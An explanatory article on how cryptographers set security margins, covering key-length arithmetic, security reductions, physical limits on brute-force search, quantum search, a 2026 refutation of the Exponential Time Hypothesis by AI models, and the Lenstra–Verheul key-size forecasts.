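# How cryptographers set security margins against adversaries far stronger than today's

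## What a security margin is and whom it must hold against

Cryptography protects information with mathematical transformations, so that only someone who holds the right key can read a message or sign one. People rely on it for bank transfers, medical records and software updates, and some of that information has to stay protected for decades. A system adopted today will therefore face attackers with faster computers than anyone now owns, perhaps computers of a different kind, and with any mathematics discovered in the meantime. Cryptographers cannot test a system against those attackers, so they leave a security margin, which is the gap between what the best known attack can do and what it would need to do to break the system in use. Researchers look for the best attack through cryptanalysis, the study of how to break cryptographic systems.

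*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the three families of algorithms that most systems combine. A symmetric cipher encrypts and decrypts with one secret key, which sender and receiver share. A phone also encrypts its own storage this way. The usual choice today is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977. A public-key system has two related keys, a public one that anyone may know and a private one that its owner keeps. When a phone installs an update, it uses the manufacturer's public key to check a signature that only the private key could have produced. In RSA, the best-known public-key system, the public key contains a very large number, and anyone who can split that number into its prime factors can break RSA.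 A hash function, which has no key in its basic form, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Someone who downloads a file can compare its fingerprint with the one the publisher lists.

### What the attacker already knows

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers sent by telegraph. One was that the system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that a system's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public.

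In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon assumes that the attacker knows which system is in use, although real attackers often don't. He calls this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and in the long run realistic, because users must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as the usual routes. Shannon also treats ignorance of the system as a little extra key. If an attacker cannot tell which of four equally likely ciphers produced a message, that uncertainty is equivalent to two more binary digits of key, which add very little security, as the arithmetic below shows. Replacing a stolen design may also take years, rather than the moments it takes to replace a stolen key.

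### Counting the attacker's work

An attacker who knows everything except the key can try every key until one works, which is called brute-force search. A key of n bits (binary digits) has 2^n possible values, and on average the search succeeds halfway through. If a cipher allows no faster attack, cryptographers say it has a security level of n bits. The definition extends to systems that attackers would never search key by key. In *Key Lengths*, a 2004 handbook chapter, Lenstra says a system has security level λ if a successful attack should take effort of about 2^λ.

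*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) reports that the computer this digital-rights group built to attack DES was testing about 92 billion keys a second when it found the right one. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are about 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys, and testing half of them at that speed takes about 4.5 days. A 128-bit key has little more than twice as many bits, but the search is 2^72 times as long, so the same machine would need about 6 × 10^19 years on average. A machine a trillion times faster would still need about 59 million years.

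A longer key adds little work for the defender. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) notes that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key. Each added bit doubles the attacker's search, and doubling the length of the key squares it, as Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length* points out. Brute-force search divides evenly across machines, so doubling the attacker's budget only doubles the speed. Smart and Thomé (2021), in *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes*, cite an estimate that finding one 128-bit AES key on Amazon's rented computers would have cost about 10^25 dollars at 2018 prices, many orders of magnitude more than the world economy produces in a year.

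This difference makes generous margins possible. Blaze and colleagues concluded that, since strong encryption takes about as much computation as weak encryption, there is rarely any reason to match the strength of a cipher to the sensitivity of the message. It is simpler to encrypt every message with the strength that the most sensitive one needs.

Hash functions need a separate calculation because the attacker usually wants a collision, which is two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Someone who finds a harmless contract and a fraudulent one that collide can get a signature on the harmless one and attach it to the other. Any colliding pair will do, so the chance of success depends on the number of pairs. After hashing q random inputs, the attacker has about q²/2 pairs. With an n-bit fingerprint, each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^n, so a match becomes likely once q reaches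 roughly 2^(n/2). Lenstra gives the expected number of tries as about 1.25 times the square root of the number of possible fingerprints. This limit is called the birthday bound because the same formula, applied to 365 possible birthdays, gives about 24 people before two share one.

A fingerprint therefore needs twice as many bits as the security level it is meant to provide. SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit fingerprints, offers 128 bits of security against collisions. Smart and Thomé compare this with the whole Bitcoin network, which in 2020 was computing roughly 2^66 hashes a second. At that rate, finding a SHA-256 collision would take on the order of a hundred billion years. Finding a collision between 128-bit fingerprints would take only 2^64 hashes, or about a quarter of a second.

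Public-key systems are harder on the defender. Nobody attacks RSA by guessing keys, since factoring the number in the public key is far quicker. Smart and Thomé offer a blunt comparison: breaking a 128-bit AES key is infeasible, while breaking a 128-bit RSA key is an undergraduate project. Barker and Barker match the families as follows, with the minimum length in bits for public keys. (Elliptic-curve systems are public-key systems that rest on a different mathematical problem from RSA.)

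| Security level | Symmetric cipher | Hash function, against collisions | Elliptic-curve key | RSA key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | Triple DES, three keys | SHA-224 | 224 | 2,048 |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | SHA-256 | 256 | 3,072 |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | SHA-384 | 384 | 7,680 |
| 256 bits | AES-256 | SHA-512 | 512 | 15,360 |

Going from 128 to 256 bits of security doubles the length of the AES key and makes the RSA key five times as long. Longer RSA keys also slow the system down markedly, which Lenstra gives as the reason users of public-key systems look for the smallest key that is still safe. AES users can more easily use a longer key than they need.

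### Asymptotic and concrete cost

The RSA column grows so fast because of the way factoring methods scale. Cryptographers describe the cost of factoring a number n with the formula

L[n, r, α] = exp(α · (log n)^r · (log log n)^(1−r)),

where α is a positive constant and r lies between 0 and 1. At r = 1 the cost grows exponentially with the length of n, as brute-force search does with the length of a key. At r = 0 it grows only as a fixed power of the length, and the defender is in serious trouble. By the 1980s several quite different factoring methods had all arrived at r = 1/2, and some researchers suspected that this was the final answer. Then in 1988 John Pollard invented the method that became the number field sieve, which has r = 1/3.

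These statements describe asymptotic cost, which is how the work grows as keys grow without limit. They do not give the concrete cost, which is the work needed to factor a number of the size in use. The constant α has a correction term that shrinks to zero as numbers grow but can be large at practical sizes. It was large in the early number field sieve, which was also complicated, so some people thought the method had only theoretical value. Later work reduced the correction. An older method set the factoring record in 1994 with a number of 129 decimal digits, and the number field sieve broke it in 1996 with one of 130. Someone who chose RSA keys around 1990 from measured running times alone would have planned against the older method instead of the number field sieve.

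Lenstra estimated that a 2,048-bit number takes at least two billion times as much work to factor as a 1,024-bit one. The estimate turns an asymptotic formula into a concrete ratio by assuming that the unknown corrections at the two sizes cancel out. Lenstra conceded that this is "hardly acceptable" in theory, though it had worked well enough over limited ranges. Two billion is about 2^31, so doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits adds about 31 bits of security, while doubling a 128-bit AES key adds 128.

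Even a concrete figure such as 128 bits is a rough estimate, because it depends on how one measures the effort of an attack, and people have not fully agreed on a measure. Cryptographers commonly conjecture that AES-128 and 3,072-bit RSA both offer 128 bits of security. Under the standard formal definition, this means that no attack algorithm with a high chance of success runs in less than 2^128 time. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, argued that the conjecture, read literally, is false, because such algorithms almost certainly exist for both systems. They are no danger to anyone, since finding one would take more computation than the ordinary attack, but the definition counts only the time needed to run the algorithm afterwards. Bernstein and Lange proposed to repair the definition partly by counting the size of the attacking hardware as well as time. Lenstra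 does something similar by multiplying the time an attack takes by the price of the equipment. The choice of measure matters when comparing systems, because Bernstein and Lange found that the gap between the formal and the real figure varies from one system to another.

### Three ways an attacker can be stronger

Computing power is the easiest kind of strength to plan for. Blaze and colleagues considered attackers ranging from hobbyists to intelligence agencies and priced the equipment for each. At 1996 prices, a hobbyist with a $400 card would find a 40-bit key in about five hours, which works out to some 37 years for a 56-bit key. An agency that spent $300 million on custom chips would find the 56-bit key in 12 seconds. The agency is about a hundred million times as fast, an advantage that 27 more bits of key would offset. Against brute force, an 83-bit key would therefore hold off the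 agency for as long as a 56-bit key holds off the hobbyist. Progress in hardware can be offset the same way, with one more bit of symmetric key for each doubling in speed.

A large quantum computer would most likely break RSA, but Smart and Thomé judge that it still could not break a 128-bit AES key.

Advances in mathematics are the hardest to allow for. The chip industry plans around a steady rate of improvement and so helps to bring it about, but as Lenstra observes, nothing similar governs the pace of cryptanalysis. New mathematics also tends to weaken only one type of system, so an advance in factoring does not weaken AES. Nor can such advances be reliably predicted. Blaze and colleagues wrote that nobody can look at a cipher and determine whether a shortcut exists. Their own calculations assumed that none did, which they called a rash assumption. They reported that prudent designers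 might use keys two or three times as long as brute force alone would require.

Whether a longer key helps depends on how the work of the new attack grows with key length. If an attack cuts the work on an n-bit key from 2^n steps to 2^(n/2), doubling the key length brings the work back to 2^n steps. But if the attack takes only n³ steps, doubling the key length makes the work just eight times as long, and no key of usable size gives any real protection.

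Both outcomes have close parallels in the history of public-key systems. The number field sieve falls between the two cases, and RSA remained usable with longer keys. Knapsack systems, which were once popular, relied on the difficulty of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. They fell out of use after cryptanalysts broke them with a technique called lattice basis reduction.

Lenstra adds that this problem is worse for public-key systems because they have few substitutes. When a symmetric cipher or a hash function turns out to be weak, its users can often modify it or switch to one of many alternatives. For users of a public-key system, a longer key may be the only response available. Public-key systems therefore depend most on added length, even though it burdens them most and an unexpected mathematical discovery is most likely to make it useless there.

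### Where designers put the margin

In a symmetric cipher, part of the margin is key length beyond what brute force could reach. Another part is extra rounds, which are repetitions of the cipher's scrambling step. Designers of ciphers and hash functions use more rounds than cryptanalysts know how to break. The extra rounds guard against shortcuts that exploit the cipher's structure, which a longer key might not stop. Triple DES adds rounds crudely, by running all of DES three times with three keys. The keys total 168 bits, but Lenstra puts the security level at only 112 to 116, and the lower figure ignores what the attacker would have to spend on memory. In RSA, the margin lies in the length of the number to be factored.

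A large security margin in one component doesn't help if another component is weaker. In Barker and Barker's example, someone encrypts a 256-bit AES key with AES-128 to send it, and the key then provides only 128 bits of security. Lenstra also warns that attackers usually get in through flaws in the protocol, the software or the users' habits, so the security level is an upper limit on how secure a system can be.

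The margin can also be expressed as a date. In guidance from 2005, NIST told US federal agencies to use at least 80 bits of security until the end of 2010, at least 112 bits from 2011 to 2030, and at least 128 bits after that. A retirement date is meant to move users off a system before its margin wears away. For secret data the date has to be earlier, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a better attack turns up. Barker and Barker give the example of an algorithm expected to be safe until the end of 2050, which nobody should use after 2040 to encrypt data that must stay secret for ten years. Some medical records have to stay private for a patient's whole life, so the last safe day to encrypt them comes decades before the algorithm is expected to become unsafe. Re-encrypting an archive with a stronger cipher does not protect copies that someone has already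 taken.

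## What proofs and physical limits can guarantee

Every security level in the last section is the number of steps in the best known attack, so it holds only until someone finds a better attack. A guarantee based on a mathematical proof or a law of physics would be firmer. Cryptographers have a complete proof of security for one very simple cipher.

### The one-time pad

To use a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and never reuse it. The sender adds the key to the message letter by letter, and the receiver subtracts it to get the message back. If the letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25 and the count starts again at 0 after 25, the key LDYQHU turns ATTACK into LWRQJE.

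An attacker who intercepts LWRQJE gains nothing by trying every six-letter key. The key USYISA decrypts the text to RETIRE, and for any other six letters there is a key that produces them. All keys are equally likely, so the attacker learns only the length of the message, however powerful their computer is.

Shannon proved this in the paper quoted earlier. He also proved that a cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Suppose an attacker with unlimited computing power decrypts the intercepted text with every possible key. Each key gives one message, so if there are fewer keys than possible messages, some messages never come up, and the attacker can rule them out.

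That makes the pad impractical for most uses. Encrypting a one-terabyte disk takes a terabyte of random key, which the owner has to keep safe somewhere else. Two correspondents must first exchange as much key as they will ever send in messages, by a route nobody can tap. An embassy can use a courier, but a web browser has no such route to a shop it is visiting for the first time. Reusing key destroys the guarantee. In the 1940s Soviet suppliers printed some pages of key twice, which let American codebreakers in the Venona project read parts of about 3,000 messages.

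Even a correctly used pad protects only secrecy. Someone who knows that LWRQJE stands for ATTACK can add the difference between RETIRE and ATTACK to the ciphertext, and the receiver will then decrypt an order to retire. This doesn't contradict Shannon's theorem, which covers only what an attacker can learn.

Practical ciphers use a short key to encrypt a lot of data, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could always find the key by trying every possible key. Their security therefore has to come from limits on computation. Nobody has proved that any such cipher is secure, and a general proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Cryptographers can only prove that a cipher is secure if certain assumptions hold.

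### How a security reduction works

A security reduction is a proof that anyone who could break a system could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard. This unproved belief is called the hardness assumption. Michael Rabin's 1979 public-key system is a good example because its whole proof fits in a few lines.

The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by n and sends the remainder. The receiver uses the primes to recover the original number. Anyone with a program that could recover it without the primes could also use that program to factor n.

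1. Pick a random number x, square it, and find the remainder on division by n.
2. Give the remainder to the program, which returns a number y whose square has the same remainder.
3. Since x² and y² leave the same remainder, n divides (x − y)(x + y) exactly.
4. Nearly every such remainder has four square roots, and the program has no way to tell which one x was. Half the time, y is neither x nor n − x. Then x − y has exactly one of the two primes in common with n, and Euclid's ancient method for common divisors finds it.

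With n = 77 and x = 10, dividing x² by n leaves a remainder of 23. If the program returns 45, whose square also leaves 23, the difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. Finding a factor this way takes two runs of the program on average, so breaking Rabin's system is as hard as factoring to within about a factor of two. Nobody has proved the same for RSA, and breaking it might be easier than factoring.

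Rabin's proof, like the one for the one-time pad, covers only the kind of attack it defines. It assumes that the attacker has only the public key and encrypted messages. An attacker who could also get the owner to decrypt numbers the attacker chooses could use the owner in place of the program and find the secret primes by the same four steps.

### Tight and loose reductions

Cryptographers call Rabin's reduction tight because its factor of two lowers the guaranteed security by only one bit. Many reductions are much looser. Suppose a reduction must run the attack 2^40 times (about a trillion) to solve the hard problem once. An attack that takes 2^88 steps would then solve the problem in 2^88 × 2^40 = 2^128 steps. If the problem needs 2^128 steps, the proof rules out only attacks faster than 2^88 steps, so a problem with 128 bits of hardness guarantees only 88 bits of security.

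At its 2020 speed, the Bitcoin network would finish 2^88 steps in 49 days. The designer would need a problem with 168 bits of hardness to get a 128-bit guarantee from the same proof. On NIST's scale, that means an RSA key between 3,072 and 7,680 bits.

One well-known loss comes from a signature method called full-domain hash, in which the signer hashes a message and applies the private RSA key to the result. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proved that a successful forger could be turned into a program for undoing RSA on a given number. The program returns that number as the answer to one of the forger's hash computations, and it succeeds only if the forger then forges a signature for that message. If the forger computes 2^60 hashes, the program has about one chance in 2^60 of choosing the right one. In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron improved the proof so that the loss depends instead on how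 many genuine signatures the forger has seen, perhaps 2^30. This strengthened the guarantee by 30 bits without any change to the signature method.

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticised designers for proving a loose theorem and then choosing key lengths as if it were tight. They also doubted that the size of the loss means much. Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang had found that the reduction becomes tight if the signer adds one extra bit to each message before hashing it. Koblitz and Menezes found it hard to believe that this bit makes signatures a billion times harder to forge in practice. They also disliked the word "proof", because it suggests certainty where there are only assumptions and because published proofs are sometimes wrong. In 2001, Victor Shoup found a gap in the 1994 security proof for OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages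 for RSA encryption.

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), a reply to an earlier version of the paper, Oded Goldreich defended rigorous definitions and proofs as the basis of modern cryptography and argued that misusing a theorem does not discredit theorems. Defenders of reductions generally add that if a hundred systems all reduce to factoring, cryptanalysts can concentrate on factoring. Even a loose reduction rules out the kind of complete break that ended knapsack systems, provided the underlying problem remains hard. The OAEP case supports both sides. An error in the original security proof went unnoticed for seven years, but it gave nobody a way to break the system, and other cryptographers soon published a correct proof for OAEP with RSA.

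However, some losses in proofs correspond to real attacks. In *Another Look at Tightness* (2011), Sanjit Chatterjee, Menezes and Palash Sarkar examined codes that let a receiver check that a message comes from someone with the right secret key. The natural proof for a large group of users loses a factor equal to the number of users, and an attack gains the same factor. With 2^40 128-bit keys in use, an attacker who needs to find only one of them can do so in about 2^88 tries, because each try could match any of the 2^40 keys.

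A designer can't tell from the reduction alone which kind of loss it contains. A cautious designer lengthens the key enough to offset the whole loss, even in a system like RSA, where longer keys slow computation considerably. Designers who don't are again relying on the best known attack to set the key length.

### The energy needed for a search

Physics sets a limit that doesn't depend on a hardness assumption. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that a computer must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it erases. T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Antoine Bérut and colleagues came close to this minimum in a 2012 experiment with a microscopic glass bead in a laser trap.

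If a machine erases only one bit for every key it tries, Landauer's bound implies that trying all 2^128 keys takes at least 9.8 × 10^17 joules. The world uses around 6 × 10^20 joules a year, or about that much every 14 hours, so the bound alone doesn't put a 128-bit key out of reach.

For now, the inefficiency of real machines puts a search of 2^128 keys out of reach. A good Bitcoin-mining chip spends roughly 1.5 × 10^-11 joules on each hash, some five billion times the physical minimum for one bit. If trying a key took the same energy, 2^128 tries would use more than eight million years of the world's energy supply. That figure reflects present engineering and will fall as hardware becomes more efficient.

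The bound is much more useful for a 256-bit key. Erasing one bit for each of 2^256 keys takes 3.3 × 10^56 joules. The sun gives out about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the search would take its entire output for about 2.7 × 10^22 years, far longer than the sun will last. Nearly three trillion suns, each shining for ten billion years, would provide enough energy. Running the computer at the temperature of deep space would cut the energy needed by a factor of only about 110.

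Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing anything. The machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear its memory. A reversible computer could test a key, undo the test and move on to the next one, with no minimum energy per key. In practice it would have to run slowly to waste little heat, and correcting its errors would require erasing bits. Nobody has built a reversible computer that could search for keys on any useful scale, but an argument about all future computers has to account for the possibility.

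Another physical limit also applies to reversible machines. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd (2000) calculated from quantum mechanics that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, even if it converted all its mass into energy for computing. No one knows how to build such a computer. It would perform 2^128 operations in less than a trillionth of a second, but 2^256 operations would take it about 7 × 10^18 years.

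All these figures assume that the attacker tries keys one by one, and they do not apply to an attacker with a better method. Physics sets a minimum energy for each step, but the number of steps depends on the mathematics of the attack. Factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number by dividing it by every smaller candidate would take up to about 2^1024 divisions, which no physical machine could do. NIST estimates that the best known method needs about 2^112 steps. At one erased bit per step, the minimum energy for that method is 1.5 × 10^13 joules, which a large power station produces in about four hours.

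### Quantum search

In 1996 Lov Grover of Bell Labs published a quantum algorithm that finds the right key among N possibilities after about (π/4)√N tries, whereas an ordinary search needs N/2 on average.

A quantum computer can work on a combination of all N keys at once, in which each key has a number called an amplitude. Reading the result gives one key at random, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. All the amplitudes start at 1/√N. Each step of Grover's algorithm tests the keys in combination, which flips the sign of the right key's amplitude, and then reflects every amplitude across the average.

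With four keys, each key's amplitude starts at 1/2. After the flip, the right key's amplitude is −1/2 and the other three are still 1/2, so the average is 1/4. Reflecting around 1/4 takes the three wrong keys to 0 and the right key to 1, so a measurement is certain to give the right key. With a larger number of keys, N, each early step adds about 2/√N to the right key's amplitude, so about √N steps bring it close to 1.

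For a 128-bit key, Grover's algorithm cuts the work from about 2^128 tries to about 2^64. Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if all it can do is test keys. Longer keys can therefore fully offset this attack, since a 256-bit key takes about 2^128 quantum tries. The proof doesn't cover quantum attacks that exploit the inner workings of a particular cipher.

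Unlike an ordinary search, Grover's algorithm also gains little from running on many machines, because its steps must run in sequence. If S machines split N keys, each searches N/S keys in about √(N/S) steps, so the search finishes only √S times faster. In 1999 Christof Zalka proved there is no essentially better way to share the work.

A quantum computer that makes a million tries a second would take about 460,000 years to find a 128-bit key. To finish in one year, an attacker would need about 210 billion of these computers, because the number of machines required grows with the square of the speedup. This is a large part of why Smart and Thomé expect AES-128 to survive quantum computers that would break RSA.

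### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Security reductions rest on beliefs about which problems are hard. In October 2026, one of the best-known such beliefs, about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, turned out to be false. The Chinese-language news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains the puzzle with switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. With n switches, there are 2^n settings to try.

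In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) time, for some constant c greater than zero. If ETH is true, a better algorithm might reduce the constant in the exponent, but the time would still grow exponentially with n. Many researchers have assumed ETH to show that other problems are hard too.

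Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from two years earlier on why people believed several unproven conjectures about the difficulty of computational problems. The first reason given for each is that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, which the notes describe as worth mentioning but "not mathematical evidence". Confidence that factoring is hard and AES is secure depends largely on similar failed searches.

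OpenAI announced on October 26 that one of its AI models had refuted ETH. Anthropic had an independent refutation, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both companies also produced versions in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

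2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))),

where the O allows for a constant factor. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every fixed c.

Experts have since been working to understand and simplify the result. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists simplified proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali within days of the announcement. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, is leading a review of OpenAI's proof with Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed ETH. According to 许, Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable. The group plans to produce a fully readable proof and to meet online by the end of 2026 and in person in 2027. The newest contribution is an 18-page, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that takes a different route, which *An elementary refutation of ETH*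 (Cook, 2026) reported on November 28. Mazor and Pass credit the main ideas to themselves and describe extensive help from ChatGPT.

The algorithms are useless at any size that a computer could handle. With a million switches and logarithms to base 2, the fraction in the exponent is about 0.97, which saves almost nothing even before the hidden constant is included. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does more than exhaustive search. The version with the best running time is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the switches and rules of the puzzle). That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The version in the main text of OpenAI's paper remains an exhaustive search up to 2^(10^10)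 variables.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older ones. For 3-SAT problems with as many clauses as variables, a tighter analysis lowered the estimate from about 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is still around 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables.

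A belief about asymptotic cost can therefore be false without changing any concrete security margin. Nobody had to lengthen an AES or RSA key because of these algorithms. Even a practical version would not automatically be a threat. An attacker can write the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT problem, but that problem needs a variable for each intermediate bit of the encryption, tens of thousands in all, while a direct search covers only the 128 bits of the key. Lance Fortnow makes the same point in Computational Complexity about the subset-sum problem behind knapsack systems. The best algorithm for it still takes about 2^(n/2) time, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

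Much of the theory built on ETH also survives in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with it. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old results need only a slight change in the exponent. For a version of 3-SAT on flat diagrams, for example, ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, while the older hypothesis rules out exponents of n^(1/2−ε). Some finer distinctions are lost, and the paper lists weaker conjectures to use if this one also fails.

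The episode is less reassuring about how people arrive at hardness assumptions. ETH had lasted 27 years, and many experts' failure to find a faster algorithm turned out to be poor evidence that none existed. A new idea can also become practical after a slow start, as the number field sieve did between 1988 and 1996. Majdoddin gives some reason to think that the 3-SAT algorithms won't do so soon. He proved that, counting only the main term of the running time, no algorithm in a broad family that includes Anthropic's can help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm lies outside that family, but its crossover point stays near 2^370,000 even with improvements that Majdoddin considered justified but did not prove. Neither result limits what someone might do with a different idea, and later attacks on lattices did use the refutation (see the section on post-quantum keys).

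## Choosing key lengths by forecasting computing power

Proofs and physical limits don't show how much computing power attackers will be able to afford in ten or thirty years. In the 1990s cryptographers began to forecast this explicitly. They worked out what an attack would cost at current prices, estimated how fast that cost would fall, and chose a key long enough to keep the attack out of reach for as long as the data mattered. Most of these forecasts use Moore's law, taken to mean that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. Each doubling reduces a symmetric key's security margin by one bit, which adds up to about 13 bits over 20 years.

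### What it cost to find a key in 1996

In November 1995, seven cryptographers and computer scientists prepared advice on how long symmetric keys should be. They included Whitfield Diffie, who invented public-key cryptography with Martin Hellman, and Ronald Rivest, the R in RSA. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, supported their one-day meeting in Chicago. The group's member companies had a commercial stake in the advice because US policy generally limited the mass-market software they could export to 40-bit keys. Blaze and colleagues published the advice two months later in the report on minimum key lengths quoted earlier.

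They compared three kinds of hardware. An ordinary PC was an expensive way to search for keys, because the buyer also paid for a keyboard, a disk and a video card. A $200 programmable chip, which its owner could configure for one calculation, could test 30 million DES keys a second. That was a thousand times as fast as a PC at about a tenth of the price. A custom-made chip tested 200 million keys a second and cost only $10, but the buyer had to pay for the design and order in bulk.

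They calculated the cost per key by assuming that the equipment would run continuously for three years. A small business with $10,000 of programmable chips would need 556 days on average to find a 56-bit key, so it would find about two keys in that time, at about $5,000 each. Buying more chips makes the search faster but doesn't change the cost per key.

| Attacker | Budget | Hardware | Time to find a 56-bit key | Cost per 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
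|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $400 | Programmable chip | 38 years | $5,000 | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | Programmable chips | 556 days | $5,000 | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 3 hours | $38 | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 6 minutes | $38 | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 12 seconds | $38 | 75 bits |

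A 40-bit key gave no real protection against any of these attackers. Custom chips could find one for a tenth of a cent, and two French students had recently used idle computers at their school to recover one from Netscape's software in a few days.

The recommendation of at least 75 bits came from the last row. The agency's machine would need about 70 days to find each 75-bit key, so it would find five a year at roughly $19 million apiece. Blaze and colleagues remarked that the victims would have to be "fat targets indeed". They added 14 bits for 20 years of Moore's law and rounded the total up to 90. The 20 years allowed for the working life of the equipment and the life of the secrets it protected.

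Blaze and colleagues also ran the calculation backwards. A 75-bit key in 1995 corresponded to a 61-bit key in 1975, when the US government proposed DES with 56-bit keys. Critics at the time estimated that a $20 million machine could find one DES key a day. Five more bits would have made each key 32 times as expensive to find, which they thought was enough to put the attack just out of reach.

### The Lenstra–Verheul formula

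The 1996 advice covered one type of cipher and relied on one view of who the attacker was. Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul wanted a method that readers could adjust. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, they complained that it was often hard to tell what existing recommendations were based on, other than commercial appeal. They expressed each of their own assumptions as a number with a default value, and they fixed the defaults before calculating any key lengths.

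They measured effort in MIPS-years. One MIPS-year is the work that a VAX 11/780, a computer from the late 1970s, does in a year. An ordinary PC in 1999 did about 450 MIPS-years of work a year. Breaking DES by brute force took about 5 × 10^5 MIPS-years, or about 1,100 years on one such PC. Volunteers on the internet did it in about four months in 1997.

The forecast for symmetric keys uses these inputs:

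- s is the last year in which the user would have trusted DES. The default is 1982.
- m is the number of months in which computing power doubles. The default is 18.
- t is 1 if m describes what a dollar buys, and 0 if computing power doubles regardless of price. The default is 1.
- b is the number of years in which an attacker's budget doubles. The default is 10, roughly the rate at which the US gross national product had grown since 1975, without adjusting for inflation.
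- v is the number of times slower the new cipher is than DES. The default is 1.

If breaking DES was out of reach in year s, then in a later year y the same should hold for an effort of

5 × 10^5 × 2^(12(y − s)/m) × 2^(t(y − s)/b) MIPS-years.

The first power of two allows for faster computers and the second for richer attackers. Since each doubling takes one more bit of key, the minimum length in bits is

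56 + (y − s)(12/m + t/b) − log₂ v.

For 2026, y − s is 44 years. Faster computers add 12 × 44/18 = 29.3 bits, richer attackers add 44/10 = 4.4 bits, and the last term is zero. Including the initial 56 bits, the total is 89.7, so the key needs 90 bits. A strength of 89.7 bits corresponds to about 7 × 10^15 MIPS-years of work, or 16 trillion years on a PC from 1999.

The formula adds a little over three-quarters of a bit each year. It reaches 112 bits in 2055 and 128 bits in 2076.

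Blaze and colleagues had recommended 75-bit keys for 1996, while Lenstra and Verheul's formula gives 67 bits. Both groups used the same version of Moore's law, so the difference comes from their starting points. Blaze and colleagues chose a key length to resist an intelligence agency with $300 million to spend. Lenstra and Verheul started from the key length that had been good enough for business in 1982.

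### Letting the user name a year

The choice of the year s, which Lenstra and Verheul call the security margin, sets how cautious the recommendation is. They rejected a more obvious rule, that breaking a key should take, say, a million times as much work as the hardest attack anyone had carried out. The factor of a million is arbitrary, and some users would always want a different one. For some systems, nobody had published a useful record. They also thought it naive to assume that published attacks were the best anyone could do.

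Most people who buy encryption have no intuition about a factor of a million, but many had experience of DES. Their company had used it until a certain year, and the decision to stop reflected a view about acceptable risk. That view also covered attackers who search only some of the keys. Someone who tries 1 per cent of the keys has a 1 per cent chance of success, and anyone who trusted DES had accepted that chance.

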